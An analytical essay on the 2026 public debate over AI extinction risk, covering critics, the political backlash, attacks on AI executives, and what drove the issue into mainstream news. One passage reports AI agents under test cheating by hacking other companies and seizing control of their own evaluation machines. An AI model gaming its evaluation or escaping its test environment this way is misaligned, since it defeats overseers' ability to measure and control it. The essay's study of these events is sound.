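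Critics on the left often say that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence distracts people from existing harms, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance. Texas Public Radio associates this view with AI ethics researchers. Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, is among the best known of them. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of such a distraction among readers in their experiments, but they did not study institutions.

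Philip Ball made a broader argument after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball wrote that the industry had set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. He thought this framing was the real problem, whatever probability the insiders gave. As an example of a credulous interviewer, he cited a BBC presenter who could only say "Wow" when Hinton called an estimate of more than 10 percent "not unreasonable". He also cited the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to how news outlets were deciding who counts as an expert.

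Gary Marcus (2026) attacked Coxon's forecast in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calling the focus on the end of the world absurd and saying it had made AI's real harms worse. But he also defended Coxon, objecting that people apparently on the right were spreading lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

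Conservative coverage of that month's protests treated them as staged. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* on the website Legal Insurrection, put the word "protests" in quotation marks. But T-shirts only show that somebody organized the event, and she described the San Francisco marchers as a small contingent, which doesn't suggest a lavish operation. Three days later Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, made a more substantial criticism. An OpenAI agent had breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. Korman took this as evidence that AI's real danger is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" worsens that danger.

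### Alexander's answer to the corporate-plot theory

In October, Scott Alexander replied to people who thought AI companies were behind the warnings. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) distinguished three versions of the theory. Companies might exaggerate AI's power to win customers, by implying that a system able to kill everyone can also do office work. They might want to distract newspapers from plagiarism and water use. Or they might hope that governments will trust only a few large companies with such a dangerous product and ban everyone else. Alexander thought all three were clearly false, and that any such plot would be incredibly dumb.

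His best evidence came from people with no AI products to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He added that Yoshua Bengio had turned to activism without working for a major AI company, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in equity to speak out, refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024.

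Alexander also found that company leaders had voiced these fears long before they had companies. In October 2013, when Dario Amodei did not work in technology, he discussed the danger at length with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Brockman later co-founded the super PAC network Leading the Future.

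This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell a product. It is a weaker answer to Ng, because a person can sincerely fear a technology and still favor rules that competitors can't afford to follow. Proof of sincerity doesn't weaken Ball's argument, since he thinks the industry now seems to believe its own myth.

The suspicion also applies more to measured advocates than to those who want a ban. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates were not raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw a real risk that many were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

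### What Steven Pinker objects to

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objects mainly to the extinction scenarios themselves. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged him on Twitter to a public debate. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people feared AI only because they were male and that their unconventional lifestyles made them untrustworthy.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined to debate, saying that debates are a spectator sport. He denied ever calling Alexander names and praised his brilliance and integrity. But he stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that uses human bodies as raw material because its only goal is to make paperclips.

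According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, Pinker objected to doom scenarios mainly because they confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. He found it ironic that many people driving the race came from the community that had warned about it. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wanted careful safety engineering based on independent oversight, accountability and human control.

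These are close to what many moderates ask for, so an advocate who described only those dangers might win Pinker's support. Giving a moderate estimate of the chance of extinction would not be enough to win it. Alexander had put the chance at 20 percent in June, and Pinker still thought the underlying story was wrong.

Alexander (2026) answered Pinker at length on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. The letter begins with Pinker's claim that doomers treat intelligence as a quantity that can rise from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

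Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly smarter than GPT-3, that later models will be smarter still, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He cited studies showing that different mental abilities rise and fall together in rats and primates, as they do in people, and said the same was true of successive AI models. He also pointed out that in 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome the failures of early ones, which could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. GPT-4 handled that sum easily.

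Alexander was right that models would keep improving. But their progress does not show that an AI would want to dominate anyone, and a very intelligent system might still have to wait for slow experiments.

The exchange became personal anyway. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable and said he would have liked to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage, asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. Pinker used that question as the first heading of a much longer reply on 23 November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, then sends drones after the survivors.

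Pinker noted that 2027, which the authors had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away. But in the passage he quoted, the scenario dates extinction to mid-2030, not 2027. He also reported that Alexander's estimates of the risk ran from one in five to one in three, so Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive. A vivid story can therefore attract much the same ridicule as a confident prediction, even when its author doesn't expect it to come true.

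### Who promoted the September backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) traced the attacks that followed Coxon's resignation. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, then sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticized the evaluation group METR or argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. Johnston is himself an advocate who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises.

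Johnston found that versions of each line of attack had circulated for years but spiked right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Leading the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or other groups that oppose regulation. The White House retweeted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time Trump described fears of AI "taking over the World" as "a HOAX". But some prolific critics had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left, including Jim Stewartson, who dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

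These connections are relevant, but they don't prove that anyone coordinated the attacks. Coxon's thread had 173 million views, enough to provoke a burst of criticism without coordination. Johnston also searched specifically for attacks on AI safety, so he had no comparable collection of posts defending it. He acknowledged that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and also deserve skepticism. He concluded that the charge of running a paid campaign fits the accusers as well as their targets. His evidence supports that conclusion, but it is irrelevant to whether the warnings are true.

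In May 2026, the journalist Robert Wright wrote that the pro-AI lobby was smearing Bernie Sanders and Max Tegmark, both supporters of a treaty, as stooges of China. Wright later joined Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

| Charge | Made by | Target | Would it reach someone with a 10 percent estimate and small demands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not kill everyone by 2030 | Marcus | An alarming forecast with a near date | Much less |
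| Most doom scenarios are preposterous | Pinker | The story of how AI kills everyone | Yes, if they tell such a story |
| The story is unfalsifiable | Barnett and colleagues | The form of the argument | Yes |
| Fear attracts investors and burdens competitors | Ng, in The Batch | Companies' motives | Yes, especially company staff |
| The industry has framed the debate | Ball, in Prospect | Who counts as an expert | Yes |
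| "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Sacks | Money and organizations | Yes, if the same donors support them |
| "Americanism, not effective altruism" | A Pentagon account | Group identity | Yes, if they have ties to effective altruism |
| Stooges of China | The pro-AI lobby, according to Wright | Cooperation with China | Probably not |

Only Marcus's charge depends much on how alarming the forecast is, so measured language would protect advocates from fewer of these attacks than its supporters hope. It might still make the attacks less persuasive, since the label "doomer" would not fit the movement as well if its best-known book asked for safety audits.

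### Whether AI risk has become a party issue

In Congress and among activists, AI still divided each party. In 2025, 99 senators from both parties voted to strike the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Sanders had endorsed a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI and holding its makers accountable. Labor unions and a conservative think tank signed it too.

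In September 2026 Bannon and Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. According to Texas Public Radio, Sanders called for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator, but also wanted to cut China off from American AI technology. The two men can easily campaign together against AI companies, but they would have more trouble writing a policy together, because China is unlikely to sign a treaty with a country that is trying to deny it technology.

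The Trump administration was divided as well. Shapira links to a report of a rift over AI between Sacks and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Soon after Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax, he held a summit with AI executives, who promised to police themselves.

In 2025, the Pew Research Center found almost no difference between Republican and Democratic voters, with about half of each group more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. But Pew's question didn't mention extinction, and people answered it more than a year before Trump's post.

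Campaign money gives politicians a clearer reason to take sides. Leading the Future has supported candidates from both parties, but its founders have given mostly to Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's contributions at $116 million and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million. Public First, a rival network with ties to Anthropic, supports stricter rules. The two networks opposed each other in several primaries, then largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election.

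Democrats won the November midterms decisively. Leading the Future lost most of the competitive races it entered, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, though it had given most of its money to candidates who already expected to win. In South Carolina, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost with 46.5 percent of the vote in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

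But Republicans were doing badly almost everywhere, so Graham might have lost without the industry's help. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. This result combines two subjects and doesn't show which policies those voters wanted. The winners whom Miller and colleagues describe mostly campaigned on data centers or the power of technology companies, not extinction.

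The election could still divide the parties over AI. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, wants the new Democratic majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Republicans who owe their seats to those billionaires would then have both a partisan and a financial reason to resist, even if nobody mentioned superintelligence. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to both camps had already polarized the field, which weakened policy on AI's effects on civil rights.

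Some of the spending is still bipartisan. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent over $1 million against a Democratic congressman in California and a similar amount against a Republican candidate in Montana. Both candidates lost. Leading the Future spent more than $300,000 in the primaries to support Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat. In September, Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million.

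Felix de Simone of PauseAI US worries about the example of climate campaigners, who also once had prominent Republican allies. President George H. W. Bush signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and Newt Gingrich appeared with Nancy Pelosi in a 2008 advertisement calling for action on climate change. Gingrich later disowned the advertisement, so the partnership between Bannon and Sanders may not last either.

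But the history of climate change gives little support to the idea that confident language causes polarization. The United Nations' panel of climate scientists has attached explicit levels of confidence to its findings for more than twenty years, and American politicians divided over the subject anyway. Fossil fuel companies lobbied hard against proposed remedies that would have cost them a great deal. If that lobbying was an important cause of the division, the size of a demand matters more to polarization than the confidence of the claim, and a ban on superintelligence is more likely to polarize than a rule on safety tests. The smaller demand also carries risk, since AI companies and investors fought even SB 1047.

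## Whether extinction warnings lead to violence

In 2023, some critics of Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay predicted that warning people of extinction would get someone killed. AI companies now have a stronger reason to make that charge, after an alleged threat against OpenAI's staff and a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. Nobody died in either incident, and by the summer of 2026 no court had ruled on the facts of either case.

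### The lockdown at OpenAI

OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on Friday 21 November 2025. According to Transformer, the authorities and the company's security staff had warned of a threat that a senior member of Stop AI had purportedly made. Attention turned to Sam Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder who had stormed out of a planning meeting that month.

Stop AI said Kirchner had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to funds. It said his "volatile, erratic behavior" and statements renouncing nonviolence had made the victim fear he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Wilkins quoted this statement in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* but cautioned that it was not yet clear whether Kirchner had made the threats. Fortune (2026) identified the alleged victim as Matthew Hall, the leader who had moved the group away from talking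 only about extinction. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, so most public information about his state of mind comes from Stop AI, which had just fallen out with him.

Kirchner believed the warnings. Techdirt quotes a press release for an event on the morning he disappeared, in which he said that letting OpenAI develop superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of everyone on Earth. But he said this to explain why he had blocked OpenAI's doors, for which he was awaiting trial. If he did turn to violence that November, his belief in the warnings can't be the whole explanation, because he had held it throughout his time as a nonviolent protester.

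### Sherman's remark

John Sherman's case involved only words. He said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down, and he later regretted the remark. When the Center for AI Safety parted with him, it said that the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Transformer argued that the remark, though hypothetical, could radicalize people already angry enough to act.

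Sherman predicted a disaster and also told his audience what a fitting response would be. An organization can forbid its staff to call such a response fitting without asking them to lower their estimates of the risk or stop mentioning extinction.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that early on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. The fire damaged a gate but injured nobody, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he had traveled to San Francisco to kill the chief executive. It also notes that a complaint contains only allegations and that he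 is presumed innocent.

In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) describes a document that police found on Moreno-Gama. The writer called for killing AI executives in one part and discussed "our impending extinction" in another. He also wrote that he had to act himself to prove he was sincere. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

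He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server under a name that referred to the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. PauseAI told the authorities that he was not a member and had posted there two years earlier, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026).

California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. Federal prosecutors brought separate charges over the device and the damage. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that she accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into one that could bring a life sentence.

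The FBI called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". That doesn't rule out Ward's account, because a person in psychosis can still make plans. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June the police were trying to find out whether anyone had helped the accused man. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported on 8 July that he was receiving treatment and that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

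FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that federal authorities were labeling the attack domestic terrorism. But the local United States attorney, Craig Missakian, had said only that they would treat it as terrorism if the evidence showed that the accused man meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

### How campaigners and OpenAI responded

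PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Future of Life Institute condemned it too. Stop AI, which had condemned violence after the November lockdown, now said it had removed both its founders, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, in 2025. (Reichstadter's own legal trouble came from nonviolent protests.)

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Altman was more conciliatory. He wrote that he had underestimated the power of words and asked people to de-escalate, but called the fear and anxiety about AI justified and welcomed good-faith criticism. His remark about words referred to an "incendiary article", which SFist took to be an unflattering *New Yorker* piece about him, so he may not have been thinking of extinction warnings.

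Lehane's accusation is awkward for OpenAI because Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Transformer points out that the same writing about AI doom also helped inspire Altman to found the company. Lehane could answer that he objects to inflammatory language and not to the idea, though the public excerpts from the defendant's writings don't show whether such language influenced him more than a sober warning would have.

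### The lesser of two evils

According to the argument that warnings cause violence, a listener who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone, and that force is justified to stop a killer, might conclude that he is justified in attacking the executives. Transformer compares this to the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The magazine suggests that a radicalized young man who accepts the book's thesis might see burning down an executive's house as the lesser of two evils.

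Comparing an attack on an AI executive to pulling the lever in the trolley problem assumes that the attack would work. The lever diverts the trolley, but after an attack on one executive, every other company would keep building the same technology. A person can therefore believe the most extreme warning and still have no justification for violence. But this argument can only deter people who reason that far, and someone who is enraged or psychotic may not.

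Lower estimates of the probability of extinction would not remove the danger of violence. A 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Anyone willing to kill one person to prevent that many deaths would reach the same conclusion at 10 percent as at 95 percent. Near-certainty could still be more dangerous if it makes people feel they have nothing to lose, but that is a guess about psychology.

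People also excuse violence against executives without believing that humanity is in danger. While people in AI safety condemned the attack on Altman's home, some Reddit and Instagram users with no apparent connection to the field cheered it. Transformer compared them to admirers of Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. The technology journalist Brian Merchant argued that anger at AI executives extends well beyond AI safety, because people see them as billionaires who answer to almost nobody. Less alarming extinction warnings would do little to reduce that anger.

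### The climate comparison

Transformer argues that if warnings of existential stakes reliably radicalized people, decades of such warnings from climate campaigners would have provoked more violence than they have. Hundreds of millions of people have heard those warnings, so even a small effect might have led to repeated attacks on oil executives.

But climate warnings differ from the book's thesis in ways that may matter. Mainstream climate scientists don't tell people that everyone will almost surely die. Responsibility for emissions is also spread across billions of people, whereas a handful of companies with famous leaders build the most advanced AI. The comparison is good evidence against the general claim that talk of existential danger leads people to attack others, but weaker evidence about the effect of telling people that a few named executives are about to kill them. Some climate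 activists have also sabotaged equipment and buildings.

The magazine also argues that political organizing gives angry people a better outlet than violence, and that they would lack this outlet if the AI safety community stayed silent. The two cases give limited support to this argument. Kirchner had an outlet in the protest group he helped to found, but he rejected the group's rules, if Stop AI's account is accurate. Moreno-Gama had found PauseAI's forum, but he posted only 34 messages there over a couple of years, so he was hardly an active campaigner.

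Members of an organization can notice when one of them gives up on nonviolence and can warn others, but nobody, including the author, is in a position to notice when a solitary reader of a book does. Stop AI's members say they heard Kirchner renounce nonviolence, and they made their fears public. But Transformer warned after the lockdown that a growing movement inevitably loses control over what individuals will do in its name. Organizing could lower the chance that any one angry person turns violent but also increase the number of angry people.

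### What so few cases can show

The cases show that people who say they fear extinction can face serious accusations, but not that the warnings made violence more common. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million people believe the warnings, and that over a few years one person in 10 million would attack or threaten an AI company whatever they believed. There would then be one case among believers on average, and about a 26 percent chance of two or more. If the warnings tripled the rate, there would still be about a 42 percent chance of two or fewer. Two cases would therefore be unsurprising whether or not the warnings had an effect.

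The defendant's writings are better evidence of how he justified himself than of what caused him to act. FOX 11 Los Angeles noted that nobody yet knew what had led him from online discussion to violence. If Ward is right about the psychosis, the defendant might have fixated on some other fear if he had never read about AI. Or illness may have made him willing to attack someone, and the warnings may have led him to choose Altman. In that case, the warnings would have shifted danger toward AI executives without increasing the total amount of violence.

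Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police also arrested two people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house, then released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. Their motive is unknown, so the shooting is not evidence for or against Lehane's theory, and it would be misleading to attribute every attack on an AI executive to extinction warnings.

A trial might show what the defendant read and when he began planning. To learn whether warnings raise the risk of violence in general, researchers would need several years of records of threats against AI companies, including threats from people angry about jobs, art or data centers. They could then check whether threats that mention extinction rose faster than the rest when the warnings reached more people.

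### Why advocates say violence would fail

PauseAI forbids all illegal activity. Stop AI's members are willing to be arrested for blocking doors, but the group rejects violence. On its website, which Morgan quotes, the group says that "non-violent resistance is the only answer" and that nonviolent movements can succeed quickly when enough people cooperate. Violence would also give the jury at its members' trial a reason to ignore what they said about AI.

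Yudkowsky argues that if an attack put an AI company out of business, rivals would absorb its chips and staff, so only a law that applies everywhere would help.

An attacker might hope to inspire others or frighten the whole industry instead. The U.S. Department of Justice says the document included a call for others to join its author's movement. But a ban requires governments to act, and attacks give them a reason to treat everyone who wants a ban as a threat. After the firebombing, Missakian promised that the authorities would not tolerate any attempt to change American life "through fear or violence". Companies could also use fear of attacks to justify more secrecy, making it harder for outsiders to find out what they are building. Experiments on other movements suggest that violence tends to reduce public support, which advocates of a treaty need more than a company with billions of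 dollars does.

These arguments are about what works, and someone who has given up on lawful politics may not accept them. A critic could also ask whether advocates would approve of violence if it did work. PauseAI's opposition doesn't depend on whether violence works. After the attack, the group said violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for".

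## What moved extinction risk into mainstream debate

Senator Ted Cruz, who had asked Elon Musk dismissively about killer robots in early 2025, called the risk from AI "scary as hell" in September 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists Cruz's remark among the political reactions within about 48 hours of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The economist Noah Smith, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, wrote that Barack Obama was urging Democrats to focus on AI risk. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it.

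In 2025, people who preferred blunt messaging expected officials to listen to warnings of extinction, but people who preferred measured messaging feared that the word "extinction" would make officials stop listening. Several prominent politicians listened in 2026, so the fear was at least too general. But this doesn't show that blunt messaging put the subject on the national news, because there are other possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

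| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Blunt advocacy | Plain warnings get much further than cautious ones made at about the same time, and the debate repeats the advocates' claims |
| More capable AI | Concern follows new abilities, even among people who dislike the advocates |
| Visible incidents | Concern jumps soon after an AI system does something alarming |
| Insiders speaking | Concern jumps when company staff speak out, especially if they are senior or numerous |

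These causes are hard to separate because they affect one another. More capable systems can cause worse incidents, which give employees a reason to speak out. Some of those employees may have first learned about the danger from writers like Yudkowsky.

### From the spring to the July attack

As late as March 2026, Smith told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, that Shapira's and Yudkowsky's record of getting safety policies adopted was "nil", because they talked to Washington as they would to LessWrong. Yet Smith had just raised his own P(doom) sharply, partly because of AI agents. His case fits the second explanation well, since he became more worried even though he thought the advocates' messaging was terrible.

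Sanders was talking about AI's existential threat by 24 April, when Shapira announced this live in *Bernie Sanders Goes Doomer, Dwarkesh's $20K Questions + A Live Alignment Debate*. Neither the summer's incidents nor Coxon can have prompted Sanders to do so, but advocacy or better AI could have.

The American government's first strong reaction also came before the July attack, in response to what a model could do. According to Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Anthropic's Fable 5 showed such alarming hacking abilities in tests that the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it three days after its release. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. The AI researcher Stuart Russell told Gilman that the White House had quietly begun discussing a system of regulation like the one for medicines, a conversation he thought unthinkable six months earlier.

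Russell also said that the head of one AI company, whom he would not name, expected governments to step in only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell suggested this might be a cyberattack that shut down a national power grid or froze a country's financial system for weeks.

The July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, fell far short of a disaster. AI agents that OpenAI was testing tried to cheat on the test by hacking other companies, and ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, then signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The attack therefore moved people inside the companies, but the national argument about extinction did not begin for almost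 two more months.

### Coxon and the people who resigned before him

Coxon was 27 and much less prominent than several people who had already left AI companies and issued warnings. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg compares how far three resignation posts spread.

| Who resigned | When | Part of the warning | Views |
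|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Companies were "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

Coxon's post got at least 16 times as many views as Leike's. Lichtenberg calls the two posts nearly identical, which would suggest that circumstances made the difference, but Coxon's bluntness may also have mattered. Coxon told readers that their lives were at stake, while the line Lichtenberg quotes from Leike criticizes a company's priorities. Dire language was clearly not enough by itself, because Sharma's warning sounded at least as dire as Coxon's and came from the same company only seven months earlier, yet it got fewer views than Leike's.

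The public had also turned against data centers. Three organizations that track opinion found majority opposition for the first time in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. Over the summer, governors of both parties who had welcomed the industry moved to pause or restrict construction. Lichtenberg thinks this made people readier to believe the worst about AI companies, though the only evidence is that the opposition came first. If he is right, campaigners such as John Sherman, who wanted to reach people through local and everyday concerns, understood the audience better than those who led with extinction alone.

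Coxon also had support from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Two other safety researchers there, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Their support made the warning harder to dismiss than if it had come only from a young man who had quit. Axios wrote that Hubinger's support made it "vastly more explosive".

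The July letter is a better comparison than Leike's post because much less changed between the letter and the September uproar. Its signatories were far more senior than Coxon, and they wrote soon after an alarming incident. If incidents and insiders were enough, the uproar should have come in July. The letter made a policy request, whereas Coxon and Hubinger talked about people dying. This suggests that blunt messaging contributed to the uproar, but it is only one comparison. One person's resignation also makes a better story than an open letter, and by September an AI had just solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics.

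Coxon may also have been lucky. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it to others who do the same. Something as trivial as the time of a post can start a cascade, which can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If Coxon was lucky, the 100 million views don't show that the wording was unusually persuasive, and the next person who copies it may reach very few people.

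The warnings that spread widely were blunt, but they didn't claim that extinction was nearly certain. Hubinger said only that the chance was above 10 percent. The events of September therefore support Soares's advice to name the danger without embarrassment more than they support leading with the book's conclusion. The book's view did reach some ordinary news audiences. Aaron Scher of MIRI told the public affairs broadcaster TVW that building superintelligence with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong", but he also cited a median estimate of about 10 percent from surveyed AI researchers.

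Advocates probably had more influence than the view counts suggest. Writers like Yudkowsky had spent years persuading people in the industry to take extinction seriously. In Britain, where ControlAI had already won over more than 100 lawmakers, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence within days of Coxon's post. But journalists named other immediate causes. In October, Marketplace credited the Hugging Face hack, the resignation and insiders' alarming estimates.

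### Amodei's essay and the White House

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and proposed a three-step plan for doing so. According to Smith, Amodei said he was more worried because of the Hugging Face attack and the possibility that AI would soon improve itself without human help. These reasons fit the explanations based on incidents and better AI. The timing suggests that public pressure may also have influenced him, though he would have had little reason to say so.

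Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with Amodei on a coordinated slowdown. The year before, no head of an American frontier company had signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. They still had not accepted a prohibition, but a slowdown went much further than the testing and transparency promises of earlier years.

Extinction warnings had reached the people who could order a halt, but had not persuaded President Trump, the most powerful of them. Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed the slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Trump had also signed executive orders to limit state regulation. TVW reported that he preferred a voluntary arrangement where developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release.

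### What METR found at Anthropic

While Amodei was calling for a slowdown, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, measuring its pace of AI development. They published their findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate.

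The most precise estimate came from Anthropic's own index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It guessed that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Employees using the latest internal model said it made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

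Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Mother Jones noted that METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on their cooperation. One of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

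In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said the acceleration from AI was "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version said it was "plausible" that the company had exceeded that. METR said publicly that the published version had understated the acceleration. This is a good example of the watering-down that MIRI complained about in 2024.

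### How far the moderates moved

Many people in AI safety became more alarmed that month. Their statements cover different events and periods, so the numbers in them can't be compared directly.

| Person | Statement in November 2026 | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that "AI misalignment issues prevent you from going about life normally" | Within a year |
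| Paul Christiano, in a lecture | "a high risk of an AI takeover" | Within three years |
| Christiano, in the same lecture | "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast as they can | None given |
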